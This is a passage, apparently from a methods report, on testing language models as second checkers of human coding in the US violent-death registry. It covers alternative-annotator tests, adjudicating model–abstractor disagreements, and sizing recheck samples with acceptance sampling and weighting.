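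### A version for records with different coders

In most registries, no group of people has coded the same hundred cases. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed that requirement in November 2026. Each record still needs at least three human labels, but they can come from different people on different records. The test works as follows:

1. Draw records at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set.
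2. For each record, draw three of its human labels. Make a copy of the three in which the model's label replaces one of them at random.
3. Calculate the agreement among the all-human labels and among the mixed labels, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two coders.
4. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha, and add a margin equal to 10% of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).
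5. Repeat this a few hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

If the human alpha is 0.70, for example, the margin is 0.03, so replacing one of the three coders with the model must not lower alpha below about 0.67. The margin shrinks as people agree more, which makes sense because the model's disagreement is harder to justify when humans find the question easy.

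Because alpha corrects for chance, this test catches a model that always answers no. In the earlier example, where a circumstance is present in 10% of the records and three experts are always right, replacing one expert with that model lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.46, and the model fails because the margin is zero.

Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data, where they knew whether the model was more accurate than the people. A better model passed 98% of the time with 200 records and 88% with 100. Worse models passed less than 5% of the time. They also checked the test on one real dataset with known answers, a set of small photographs to sort into categories. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

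They then ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset passed, or 35.3%. When each model used its best prompt, 95 passed, or 47.3%. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every text model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about how lonely people were. The human annotators agreed very well on that dataset, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of them with a model lowered alpha to 0.61 at best. That is one dataset, but it is closer to the registry's mental health variables than restaurant reviews are.

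The 47.3% is probably a little too high, because a model that gets up to five prompts has up to five chances to pass by luck. An agency that tries several prompts and keeps the one that passes should test that prompt again on new records.

The usual advice for both tests is to use about 100 records, which is also too few for many of a registry's variables. Omar and colleagues' simulations had four possible labels, and they note that yes-or-no questions need more records. For a circumstance present in 1% of cases, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no positive cases. They also advise against using their test when human alpha is below 0.2, because a model that guesses at random can start to pass when people barely agree. In their simulations, this happened when alpha was below about 0.1.

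The larger obstacle is that the registry has too few labels per record. About 95% of its records may have only one, and even a recoded case may have only two. Before running either test, an agency has to pay people to code a set of records several times. The cases it already recodes are a good place to start. A state with 2,000 violent deaths a year recodes at least 100 of them, and adding a third independent coder to each would produce a usable test set for the more common variables. Even then, neither test can detect errors the model shares with all the human coders.

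### How far a newer model changes the picture

*Computer assisted verbal autopsy* (Wen, Assalif and colleagues, 2025) tested three generations of OpenAI's models on a related task. In a verbal autopsy, an interviewer asks relatives about a death that happened outside a hospital, and physicians assign a cause from the account. The researchers gave the models the written narrative and the person's age and sex for each of 6,939 deaths in Sierra Leone, then compared the models' answers with the physicians'. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-3.5 scored 0.56, GPT-4 scored 0.61 and GPT-5 scored 0.71. Two older statistical programs, which used questionnaire answers instead of the narrative, scored 0.44.

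Newer models come closer to human coders, and a 2026 model would probably do better on the registry than Llama-3-70B did. But scores still varied widely. For malaria, GPT-5 scored 0.82 on children, while no model scored above 0.50 on adults. Newer models were worse on some causes. For adults with liver and alcohol-related diseases, GPT-3.5 scored at least 0.25 higher than every other model, including GPT-5.

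The scores are also inflated because Wen and colleagues kept only the deaths on which two physicians initially agreed. This removed 42% of the original 11,920 records, presumably including most of the difficult ones. Using only agreed deaths gives a cleaner standard, but a registry has to code the difficult records too.

A state program may not be able to use the strongest models. Parker notes that the registry's data rules don't allow researchers to store narratives in the cloud. Under such a rule, an agency needs a model it can run on its own machines, and good results from a commercial model don't show that a local one will work. In Omar and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with its best prompt, while the strongest open-weight model, Gemma-3-12B, passed on 8 of 17. They tested only fairly small open-weight models, so larger ones may do better.

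### A test protocol

An agency that wants to use a model as a second checker could test it with the procedure below, which combines the methods above and fixes their weak points.

The agency should first decide what evidence the model and the human coders will get. If the model will read narratives, the human coders should code from the same narratives, since otherwise differences between their labels could come from the documents rather than from how they were read. This comparison only tests how well the model reads. To learn what the narratives leave out, the agency should also have an expert label some of the same cases from the full police and coroner's files. If it can give the model those files securely, it should test the model on them too.

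The coders, the expert and the model should not see the prior label, and the prompt should not contain examples taken from the test records. Whoever writes the prompt should work on a separate set of cases and open the test set once, at the end.

The results have to reflect real prevalence. For common variables, the agency can run one of the replacement tests on a random sample of 200 or 300 records. For rare ones, it should include extra records previously labeled yes, measure the true and false positive rates, and use the two formulas above to estimate the results for the whole registry. The replacement tests assume a random sample, so they need adjustment to work on a sample with extra positives.

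Each variable then needs its own limits, which the agency should write down before it sees any results. One reasonable limit is that the model must find at least as many of the expert's yes cases as a second abstractor does. Another is a maximum false positive rate, because false positives create extra work. For a circumstance present in 1% of records, a false positive rate of 1% means about one unmatched yes answer for every matched one, and Llama-3-70B's rate on the school problem variable was fourteen times higher. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 records labeled no, with no false yes from the model on any of them. If this is too much work for a rare variable, the agency should leave that variable to people.

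The limits should also hold for each large population group. Parker trained a small language model on registry narratives about firearm homicides and compared its F1 scores across groups of victims. F1 combines the share of real cases the model finds with the share of its yes answers that are right. For whether the victim was shot at home, the model scored 0.81 for White victims, 0.70 for Black victims and 0.68 for Hispanic victims. The order reversed for whether anyone else was wounded, with scores of 0.43 for White victims, 0.64 for Black victims and 0.71 for Hispanic victims.

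These gaps come partly from prevalence. F1 tends to be lower when a circumstance is rarer, and 47% of the White victims were shot at home compared with 18% of the Black victims. An agency should therefore compare groups on true and false positive rates, not F1. But the police narratives also differ in length. In Parker's main sample, the median was 77 words for Black victims and 99 for White victims, so a model usually has less text to work from when the victim is Black. Passing on the whole sample can hide gaps between groups, because the largest group dominates the average.

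Finally, a pass applies only to the model, prompt and codebook that the agency tested. The results from Sierra Leone show that a new version can be better on average but much worse on one cause of death, so the agency needs to retest every variable in use after an upgrade. After a codebook change, it needs to retest the variables affected, and the old test labels may no longer be right. For example, when CDC moved deaths in school parking lots from one code to another, any test record with such a death needed a new label before anyone could use it to judge a model. An open-weight model stored on the agency's own machines stays the same until someone replaces it, whereas a company that hosts a model may update or withdraw it on its own schedule.

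## Reading the records on which model and human disagree

When a model disagrees with an earlier label, either the model or the human abstractor may be wrong. The best evidence from the violent-death registry suggests that the abstractor is right more often, so an agency that always adopted the model's label would damage its data. It would still miss real corrections if it dismissed every mismatch as a model error.

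### An expert reads 300 cases

That evidence comes from Ranjit and colleagues, who chose six variables on which Llama-3-70B agreed poorly with the abstractors: whether circumstances were known, other relationship problem, family stressor, mental health problem, depressed mood, and history of treatment for mental illness. They drew 150 cases where the model and the abstractor disagreed and 150 where they agreed. A suicide prevention expert on the team, with 15 years of experience, coded all 300 without seeing either label.

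The expert's reading conflicted with the abstractor's label in 38% of the records where the model disagreed with the label and 13% of those where it agreed. So when the model contradicts a label on one of these two-answer variables, the label is still probably right, but it is about three times as likely to be wrong as a label the model matches.

Reviews in other fields have produced similar splits. In *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention*, a domain expert reviewed the test messages on which a model and trained student annotators disagreed. Only the students were wrong in 39%, only the model in 55%, and both in 6%. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* covers a harder task, scoring how many other serious illnesses a patient has. When GPT-5 was given no written guidelines, reviewers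 agreed with it in 33% of the disagreements and with the human consensus in 43%. They could not settle the remaining 24%.

### The errors that a review of disagreements misses

Ranjit and colleagues stop at the two percentages, but their figures allow a rough estimate of where the errors are. On these six variables, the model agreed with the abstractors on an average of 67% of records, in test sets with equal numbers of yes and no labels. Assume that the expert was always right, and that the 38% and 13% hold across those test sets. Then 1,000 labels divide as follows:

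| Per 1,000 labels | Expert agrees with prior label | Expert disagrees with prior label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model matches prior label | 585 | 88 | 673 |
| Model contradicts prior label | 203 | 124 | 327 |
| Total | 788 | 212 | 1,000 |

About 212 of every 1,000 prior labels conflict with the narrative, and 88 of those are on records where the model and the abstractor agree. A team that reviews only disagreements never opens these records. Even if it settles every disagreement correctly, those 88 wrong labels will remain, and the model's labels will match them. The model's agreement with the corrected labels would rise from 67% to 80%, although it matches the expert on only 71% of records.

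The table also allows a rough estimate of how much a model's errors overlap with an abstractor's. Both are wrong on 88 records per 1,000, compared with about 61 if their errors were independent. That is a correlation of about 0.14, well below the 0.25 to 0.42 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between pairs of models. On this evidence, a model is a more independent check on a person than on another model.

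With only 150 cases in each group, sampling error alone means the 41% could be anywhere from about 31% to 53%. The expert's mistakes matter even more, because when the model and the abstractor are both right, any mistake by the expert looks like an error they share. If the expert misread 5% of the cases at random, correcting for this would lower the share of conflicts found among the agreements from 41% to about 33%. A misreading rate of 10% would lower it to 18%. A second expert could have reduced this uncertainty with little extra work by rereading the 20 or so agreements to which the first expert objected.

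The test sets were balanced, but most labels in the registry are "no", which adds to the uncertainty. When most labels are "no", the model and the abstractor match more often, so more of the errors could be among the matches. But a matching "no" for a rare circumstance is also less likely to be wrong, so the registry's figure could be higher or lower than 41%.

### What the expert could not see

When a code conflicts with the narrative, the abstractor may still be right, because the expert and the model read only the narratives, not the source documents behind them.

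This matters most when the abstractor entered "yes" and the expert found no evidence for it. The abstractor may have left evidence from the coroner's file out of the narrative. A "no" is harder to defend when the narrative contains evidence for a "yes", because the abstractor wrote the narrative.

Ranjit and colleagues count both kinds as inconsistencies and report them together. But their error rates for the six variables imply that in about 73% of the disagreements, the abstractor had entered yes and the model had answered no. If they drew the 150 disagreements at random, about 110 were of this kind and about 40 were the reverse. The expert objected to 57 labels, so at least 17 or so must have been yes labels without support in the narrative. The number could be much higher, though some of those labels may be correct.

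### Earlier evidence of inconsistent coding

Ranjit and colleagues expected disagreements to expose miscoded records because of an earlier study. In *A natural language processing approach to detect inconsistencies in death investigation notes*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used 267,804 suicides from 2003 to 2020 to test whether states code records the same way. They looked at three variables, which record physical health, mental health and family relationship crises shortly before death. For each state, they trained a small language model to predict the abstractors' labels, first on other states' records only and then with some of the state's own records added. If every state coded the same way, the added records should make little difference. On average, they raised the F1 score on that state by 5.4% and lowered it on the others by 1.1%.

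The evidence is strong for only one of the three variables, physical health crises, where local records helped in 36 of 43 states. For the other two, they helped in only about a third of states. Local records could also help because coroners in one state write differently from coroners elsewhere, even if the coding is consistent.

Their example of a mismatched pair is easier to interpret. In one case, the victim had argued with their parents about a school suspension the night before the suicide, and the abstractor coded a family relationship crisis. In the other, a father had withdrawn his daughter from college and she had argued with him the night before, but the abstractor did not code a crisis.

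To find such cases, Wang and colleagues divided the records into five parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the other four. They did this five times with different divisions and flagged a label only if the prediction contradicted it every time. Two trained annotators then checked 159 flagged labels for family relationship crisis in Ohio and found 89 (56%) wrong. In 87 of the 89, the abstractor had entered "no" when the answer should have been "yes."

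The strict filter may explain why more of these flags were correct than in Ranjit and colleagues' review. But the annotators checked only flagged labels, so their results can't show how many errors the method missed.

### Slips by the abstractor or the model

If the evidence is in the file and the rule is clear, either the model or the abstractor has made a mistake. When it is the abstractor, the agency should correct the label from the source documents and check whether the mistake is part of a pattern. A single wrong entry needs no further action. But 87 missed crises against 2 wrongly recorded ones looks like a habit, and an agency that finds such a pattern should retrain the abstractors and recode that variable in other records from the same office and period.

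When the model is wrong, the label should stay as it is. The agency can change the prompt, or stop using the model for that variable if the mistakes continue. It needs to test any change, because adding instructions does not always help. In the comorbidity study, adding guidelines reduced one model's disagreements with the human consensus from 55 to 43 out of 200 cases. For GPT-5, adding guidelines increased disagreements from 51 to 61, and reviewers sided with GPT-5 in only 16% of those 61, half the share without guidelines.

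### Unclear rules

Sometimes the coding rule doesn't settle the answer. *Research Domain Criteria and Deaths by Suicide* (Cochran, Chance and colleagues, 2026) quotes the registry's instructions for coding depressed mood. Abstractors may enter "yes" if the records describe the person with words such as "sad", "despondent", "low" or "unhappy", but not with words such as "agitated", "angry" or "anxious". Both lists end in "etc.", so an abstractor who reads that a man was "distraught" has to guess which list the word belongs on.

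A narrow rule can also produce disagreements even when everyone reads carefully. Cochran and colleagues had a small Llama model rate the narratives for the severity of several kinds of psychological symptoms, without using the registry's codebook. About 90% of the people who died had at least one rating high enough to suggest a need for treatment, while abstractors had coded only 28% as currently depressed. The two measure different things, so the gap does not show that either is wrong. But a model that does not use the word lists, or an expert who relies on clinical judgment, will contradict many correct labels. Before judging such cases, a reviewer needs to know whether to apply the codebook or their own view of the person's state.

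In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested whether models and people have trouble with the same texts. They took a yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. The three researchers, who were all PhD students, and 13 language models coded every text using the same written instructions. The researchers then set aside one person's labels and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed.

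In the seven tasks on which people agreed most, the models' average agreement with the third person was about 0.89 on texts where the other two agreed and 0.66 on texts where they disagreed. In the other seven tasks, the averages were 0.81 and 0.65. The models also disagreed with each other more often on texts that divided people. In the first group of tasks, two models picked at random gave different answers about 7.5% of the time when all three people agreed and 25% of the time when the people did not.

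Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous texts and rules, and conclude that a mismatch with one person's label should not automatically count against the model. That conclusion is sound, but the disagreement may also arise because some texts have a right answer that is hard to find, and people and models may both miss it.

Their experiment with a revised codebook is better evidence. For one task, they wrote clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and guidance for mixed cases. Krippendorff's alpha among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed with people more often. However, the three coders had written the new rules and had already coded the same texts, so new coders might improve less. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions, which matters for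 agencies that can run only small models on their own machines.

If a rule is unclear, the agency should therefore rewrite it and recode the records it affects. Until then, it should not count these disagreements as errors by either the model or the human coder. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models and having people read the texts on which the models disagree, since those are the most likely to expose gaps in the codebook. This works only with models that can follow the codebook, because a weak model's disagreements may be mistakes.

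Some cases will stay doubtful whatever the wording. Nakamura and colleagues propose publishing a range for these. An agency can calculate it by counting every doubtful case first as "no" and then as "yes". If 120 of 1,000 deaths clearly involved depressed mood and another 50 were doubtful, the registry would report a range of 12% to 17%. Coding all 50 as "no" might improve agreement between coders, but it would hide the doubt from anyone using the data.

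### Different evidence

An abstractor and a model may also disagree because they read different documents. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) compared six models' coding of fatal-crash narratives with official codes that people had assigned from the full crash reports. The researchers could not tell whether a given mismatch came from the model, the official coder, an incorrectly linked record or a difference between the two coding schemes. A reviewer who checks registry disagreements using only the narratives will have much the same problem.

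The reviewer therefore has to open the police and coroner's files. If the files support the abstractor's label, the label stays and someone should add the missing detail to the narrative. If they don't, the label needs correcting.

The files can be incomplete too. In *Accuracy of behavioral health variables in Oregon national violent death reporting system*, Carlson, Gilbert and colleagues (2022) linked the registry's records for 791 Oregon veterans to their Department of Veterans Affairs health records. The registry had a depression diagnosis for only 49% of the veterans whose doctors had diagnosed it in the two years before death. The figure was 45% for post-traumatic stress disorder and 17% for anxiety.

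Abstractors may have overlooked some of these diagnoses, but reviewing the case file won't uncover any that neither the police nor the coroner mentioned. The agency can find those diagnoses only with better information, for example by linking deaths to health records, as Carlson and colleagues did.

### How to settle a disagreement

The adjudicator, who settles disagreements, should code the record from the source files and the codebook before seeing either label, because people lean toward answers they have been shown. If that takes too long, the agency can show the two labels in random order without revealing which is the model's. It should also hide the model's written reasoning, because an explanation attached to only one label would reveal its source.

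It is easy to hide the wrong information from an adjudicator. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, a psychiatrist reviewed mismatches between clinicians and several models without knowing which model had produced each rating, but saw the clinician's rating, the model's rating and the model's reasoning. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it would not stop an adjudicator at a registry from favoring the human.

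The adjudicator's queue should include some records on which the model and the human agree. Otherwise, the adjudicator knows that every record is disputed, and the agency learns nothing about errors that the two share. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used this design to compare two AI judges. Its reviewers, who did not see the benchmark's labels, examined the items that at least one judge had got wrong and a control sample that both had got right.

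Adjudicators also need an option to say that a case cannot be settled. In the comorbidity study, adjudicators could not settle 23% to 33% of the disagreements, depending on the model and prompt. If the form offers only yes and no, each of those cases will look like an error by either the model or the human.

Adjudicators make mistakes too, so a second person should recheck some of their decisions. In the Korean study, a second reviewer independently classified 150 of the mismatches as either ambiguous or definite errors and agreed well with the psychiatrist (kappa 0.82). In *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026), two models transcribed a page of a nineteenth-century French medical directory, and a research assistant settled their disagreements but accidentally left every field of one entry blank. The corrected page had 1.8% of its characters wrong, compared with 1.4% in the better model's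 unedited output. Comparing the page with a second, separately corrected transcription showed the value of another check.

For each case, the agency should log the variable, both labels, the versions of the model and codebook, the decision, where the evidence was, and the cause of the disagreement. The agency can later use the causes to decide what to fix. If most disagreements caused by unclear rules involve one variable, its definition needs revision. If files from one police department repeatedly lack the needed evidence, the agency should talk to that department, because retraining abstractors will not help.

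No label should change automatically. In the estimate for the six registry variables, using the model's answer wherever it differs from the human label would correct 124 labels per 1,000 but make 203 correct labels wrong, raising the share that conflict with the expert from 21% to 29%. Even with the stricter filter in Ohio, automatic replacement would have corrected 89 labels and made 70 correct ones wrong.

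Deleting the flagged records is not a safe alternative. Among people who died by suicide in Colorado's original data, the odds that abstractors had recorded a mental health crisis were 0.68 times as high for Black people as for White people (95% confidence interval 0.49–0.93). When Wang and colleagues removed the records their method had flagged, the estimate fell to 0.51 and the interval widened to 0.07–3.7. Removing the same number of records at random hardly changed the original result. An agency should keep the original label next to any correction so that researchers can check whether the corrections affect their findings.

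### Scoring abstractors by their disagreement with a model

Once a model has read every record, it is easy to calculate how often it contradicts each abstractor. A supervisor might want to use this rate to find people who need help, or to discipline them.

In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) did something similar while building a collection of labeled car advertisements. Annotators had matched phrases in each advertisement to features in the manufacturer's catalog. The researchers had a Gemini model redo all 5,440 records and scored 44 annotator identities against its labels. They had decided in advance to flag an annotator only for scoring poorly against both the model and other people. Few records had labels from two people, and the researchers flagged nobody.

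They then removed two identities based only on the comparison with the model. One was a pilot session with 6 records and a kappa of 0.03, and the other was an annotator with 24 records and a kappa of 0.23. Kappa between people was 0.64. The researchers read every affected record and found that the task had been misunderstood in both cases. One set of labels, for example, linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. The researchers then replaced the labels on all 30 records with the model's.

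The removals look justified, but only because people read the records. Six records are far too few to judge anyone by, and the researchers made their original rule to prevent a decision based on the model alone. Another person could have recoded the 30 records fairly quickly, which would have been better than using the model's labels.

The stakes are higher for an abstractor whose job depends on the score, and the score may reflect the cases more than the quality of the work. Suppose two abstractors in different counties code mental health problems perfectly. In the first county, 44% of the people who died had such a problem, about the national figure that Cochran and colleagues report for suicides. In the second, 20% did. At the error rates Llama-3-70B had on this variable in the balanced test, it would disagree with the first abstractor on 29% of records and with the second on 14%.

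An abstractor who knew about the score could improve it by entering "no" in doubtful cases, since the model rarely disagreed with a "no" on this variable. That would worsen the registry's existing undercount of mental illness.

A high disagreement score is a reasonable way to decide which abstractor's work to look at first. A second person should then recode a random sample of that abstractor's records and a sample from a colleague who handles similar cases, without seeing the labels for either. The abstractor should be able to see the disputed records and explain the coding, since they may have relied on a page of the police file that the model didn't have.

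## Deciding how many records people should still re-check

Once a model is running, it can read every record at little cost, but each file that people recode takes time away from new cases. An agency has to decide how many records people should still recode and how to choose them. In the violent-death registry, the usual starting point is CDC's minimum of 5%.

### How 5% became the rule

CDC tightened this requirement in stages. For deaths in 2014, it asked states to do blind reabstractions of a subset of cases each year. For 2017 it requested reabstractions, and for 2019 it required them but still gave no number. The minimum of 5% appears in CDC's report on 2021 deaths and again in the report on 2023 deaths by Fowler and colleagues.

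Neither report explains the choice of 5% where it sets out the rule. The figure may be what CDC thought state programs could afford. The word "blind" also does not appear after the 2014 version. CDC may only have been shortening the text, but programs should keep the recoding blind anyway, because second coders who can see the first codes tend to leave errors in place.

Both reports say reabstraction is meant to identify inconsistencies, but neither explains how to settle one or how many are too many. CDC is more specific about problems it finds itself. *Advancing Surveillance of Violent Deaths Using the National Violent Death Reporting System* (2022), CDC's funding notice for 2023–2027 data, says a state should work to fix a narrow problem, such as a missing weapon type, within two weeks of receiving CDC's error report. For a systematic problem, the state has a month to work on a fix or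 produce a plan. If it does neither, CDC may leave its data out of multistate reports.

To meet the registry's standard for completeness, a state needs circumstance information for at least half of its deaths, which Florida and Hawaii did not have for 2021. But the annual reports set no standard for agreement between abstractors, so if a program finds that its two abstractors disagree on 15% of mental health codes, it can't use the reports to judge whether that is acceptable.

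Federal reviews of state child welfare agencies have an explicit pass mark. Reviewers read a sample of case files and interview the people involved, and a state meets the standard on an outcome if they find it substantially achieved in at least 95% of the cases (90% in a state's first review). These reviews judge casework, not coding, but they show how a strict pass mark works with a small sample. A typical review covers 65 cases. If all 65 count toward an outcome, a state can fail at most three, and a state whose true rate is exactly 95% would fall below the standard about 41% of the time.

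### What a 5% sample can measure

Suppose an adjudicator settles every difference between the two abstractors, so that the sample gives an error rate and not just a disagreement rate. If the error rate is p and the sample has n records, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In this formula, precision depends on how many records people recode and hardly at all on the number of deaths in the state. Recoding a fixed percentage therefore gives large states far more precise estimates than small ones. The table assumes a true error rate of 10%. Its last column adjusts for the slightly greater precision of a sample that covers much of a small group.

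| Deaths coded | 5% sample | Margin of error | Expected cases of a circumstance present in 2% of deaths | Records needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 8 points | 1 | 122 (12%) |
| 5,000 | 250 | 4 points | 5 | 135 (2.7%) |
| 72,093 (national, 2023) | 3,605 | 1 point | 72 | 138 (0.2%) |

Recoding 5% of records is more than enough to estimate the national error rate on a common variable to within one percentage point. But a state can't use a national average to find out whether its own abstractors have a problem. If a state with 1,000 deaths finds five errors in its 50 recoded records, its true error rate could be between about 3% and 22%. A state with 300 deaths would recode only 15 records, but it would need about 95, nearly a third of its cases, to estimate its error rate to within 5 percentage points.

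Small states also have less money for re-checking records. The funding notice estimates Wyoming's base award at about $178,000 a year and California's at about $958,000. A small program could combine several years of samples if the codebook and staff have not changed much. CDC already checks a random selection of incidents for narrative quality and compliance with the coding rules, and it could direct some of these reviews to small states.

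Rare circumstances are harder to check with a small random sample. In the report on 2021 deaths, 1.4% of the people who died by suicide were experiencing homelessness, so a random sample of 50 suicides has about a 49% chance of including none of them.

### When the sample contains no errors

A supervisor who rereads 50 records and finds nothing wrong might conclude that the coding is close to perfect. The rule of three gives a quick way to see how far that conclusion is justified. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing n records without a single error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

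p = 3 / n

If people re-check 50 records and find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. In a state with 1,000 deaths, that would be 60 wrong labels on one variable. Lowering this upper limit to 3% takes 100 records with no errors, and lowering it to 1% takes 300.

The n in this rule has to be the number of records on which the error was possible. An abstractor can miss homelessness only if the person was homeless. If 50 records include one homeless person and all 50 are coded correctly, n is 1 for missed homelessness, which is too small to set a useful limit on the rate of that error. The other 49 records limit only the rate of the opposite error, coding people as homeless who were not.

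### Accepting or recoding a batch

The 5% rule measures errors but removes few of them. Acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection, uses the errors found in a sample to decide when to look for the rest. An inspector counts the defects in a sample from each batch. If the count is at or below a limit chosen in advance, the batch passes. Otherwise, someone inspects the whole batch.

For coded records, a batch might be one abstractor's work on one variable over several months. The table shows how often a batch would pass under two possible plans.

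| Share of labels in the batch that are wrong | Recode 50, accept with 2 errors or fewer | Recode 100, accept with 4 errors or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 95% |
| 5% | 54% | 44% |
| 10% | 11% | 2% |

Both plans let most good batches through and stop most bad ones. The larger sample is much better at stopping batches with a 10% error rate. Near 5%, both plans are about as likely to pass a batch as to stop it, so an agency should choose a limit well below the error rate it could not tolerate.

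The method also limits the errors that remain. With batches of 1,000 records and the plan with 50 recodes, at most about 2.6% of labels remain wrong on average, assuming that full recoding corrects every mistake. This worst case occurs when abstractors get about 4.5% of labels wrong. Few errors remain when abstractors make few, even though most batches pass, and also when they make many, because people then recode most batches.

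That ceiling is too optimistic, because human checkers miss errors too. The recoding can also be expensive. At an error rate of 5%, nearly half of the batches fail, and people would recode an average of about 490 records per 1,000. An agency that can't afford this will be tempted to raise the limit after seeing the results, which would remove the protection the procedure provides.

### Checking more where errors are likely

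An agency can find more errors with the same number of recodes by choosing more of them from records that are likely to be wrong. It might sample heavily from new abstractors' work or from counties whose police files contain little detail. A model's disagreement with the earlier label is another sign that a record may be wrong, and probably a better one than most.

The agency may then mistake the error rate among the checked records for the error rate of the whole registry. CDC's 2014 manual for states describes the same problem in drug testing. In its fictional example, a third of victims tested positive, a third tested negative, and a third were never tested. Half of those tested were positive, but this rate was inflated because some coroners ordered tests only when they suspected drugs or alcohol. The program therefore decided to report results only from communities that tested everyone.

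A registry can correct for uneven sampling by recording each record's chance of selection and weighting the results. If people recode one in nine records from a group, each recoded record counts as nine. This works only if every record has some chance of selection, because weighting can't make up for a group that nobody samples.

The best allocation also depends on the agency's goal. If it only wants to measure the error rate, it should divide the recodes in proportion to each group's size times √(e(1 − e)), where e is the group's error rate. On the six difficult variables in Ranjit and colleagues' study, the model and the abstractor agreed on 673 records per 1,000 and disagreed on 327. The expert objected to 13% of the matching labels and 38% of the disputed ones. About 59% of the recodes should therefore go to the matching labels, because there are twice as many of them, even though each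 one is less likely to be wrong. If the agency wants to correct as many labels as possible, it should start with the disagreements.

### A mixed scheme for 1,000 records

Most agencies want both, and a mixed scheme can provide both. The model reads every record. Reviewers then reread every record where the model and the abstractor disagree, and a random sample of those where they agree. The reviewers code from the source files and don't see either label until they have finished.

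In an invented example, a state has 1,000 deaths, and the model agrees with the abstractor on one variable in 900 of the records. People reread the 100 disagreements and 100 of the agreements, and are assumed to always reach the right answer.

| | Records | Reread by people | Earlier labels found wrong | Estimated wrong in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model disagrees with abstractor | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
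| Model agrees with abstractor | 900 | 100 | 3 | 27 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 43 | 67 |

The total error rate is the average of the two groups' error rates, weighted by their size:

(100 × 0.40 + 900 × 0.03) / 1,000 = 6.7%

Without the weights, the agency would divide 43 errors by 200 rereadings and get 21.5%, more than three times too high.

The estimate is still rough because three errors in 100 records are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.6% to 8.5% among the agreements. That puts the overall error rate at roughly 5% to 12%. The uncertainty comes entirely from the agreements, since people read every disagreement. After they correct the 43 errors they found, an estimated 24 remain in the records nobody reread.

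If people instead reread 200 records chosen at random, they would find about 13 errors rather than 43. Their estimate of the error rate would have a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the mixed scheme. Using the model therefore makes the estimate only slightly more precise, but it more than triples the number of errors found for the same amount of work. These results depend on the invented error rates, and a model that often disagreed with correct labels would do much worse.

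The mixed scheme needs 200 rereadings, four times CDC's minimum of 50. A state that could manage only 50 could restrict the scheme to the more informative disagreements, such as those where the model answered "yes" and the abstractor "no" on mental health problems. It would then need to count the skipped disagreements as a separate group and sample some of them too.

### Why the sample of agreements can never be zero

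The obvious way to save money is to recheck fewer agreements. In the example, people found three errors by rereading 100 agreements and 40 by putting the same effort into the disagreements. An agency that stopped rereading the sample of agreements would halve the work and lose only 7% of the corrections.

But it would also lose its only evidence about the other 24 errors. After correcting the disagreements, it would know of no remaining errors, even though about 3% of its labels would still be wrong. On the difficult variables in Ranjit and colleagues' study, an estimated 41% of the errors would go undetected.

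The loss can get worse if the model changes. Suppose a new version disagrees with the abstractors on 60 records instead of 100, and only 20 of those turn out to be abstractor errors. The abstractors still make 67 mistakes, but the new version repeats 47 of them, so the check misses 70% of the mistakes, up from 40%. An agency that looks only at disagreements would see less work and half as many errors, and might well conclude that coding had improved.

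A sample of 100 agreements would not reliably expose this in a single year, because people would expect to find only five errors instead of three. That is another reason to retest each new version before using it. The yearly sample is still necessary because abstractors, police reports and codebooks change even when the model does not, and an old test set won't reflect those changes.

Consistent accuracy matters more to a registry than perfect accuracy. CDC's 2014 manual notes that surveillance systems often work well despite missing many cases, as long as the program documents how the missing cases differ and the level of underreporting stays fairly stable. The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If abstractors miss 10% of evictions every year, researchers can still follow the trend, but if the share they miss rises from 10% to 25% and nobody notices, researchers may report a fall in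 evictions that never happened. An agency can detect such a change by re-checking a random sample of records every year.

The rule of three helps to set its size. If people reread 100 of 900 agreements and find no errors, up to 3% could still be wrong, or about 27 records. To show that no more than 1% are wrong, they would have to reread about 250 without finding an error. (The rule gives 300, but 250 is enough when there are only 900 records to choose from.)

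### Setting the rates for several variables

The example covered one variable, but real records have many. Suppose the model checks ten variables and agrees with the abstractors on 95% of records for each. If disagreements on different variables are independent, about 400 of every 1,000 records will have at least one, and people will have to open those files. With five variables, the number falls to about 230. An agency should therefore budget by the number of files people will have to open, and consider that number when choosing which variables to check.

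The random sample is easier to share across variables. Before the model runs, the agency can draw 100 of the 1,000 records at random and have a second abstractor code each one in full from the source files. For a variable with 95% agreement, about 95 of these will be agreements, so the same 100 files provide the agreement sample for every variable. They also meet CDC's 5% minimum and preserve the comparison between two people, which the model can't provide. A program that can re-check only 50 records should still draw them at random before the model runs.

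From there, some variables need more.

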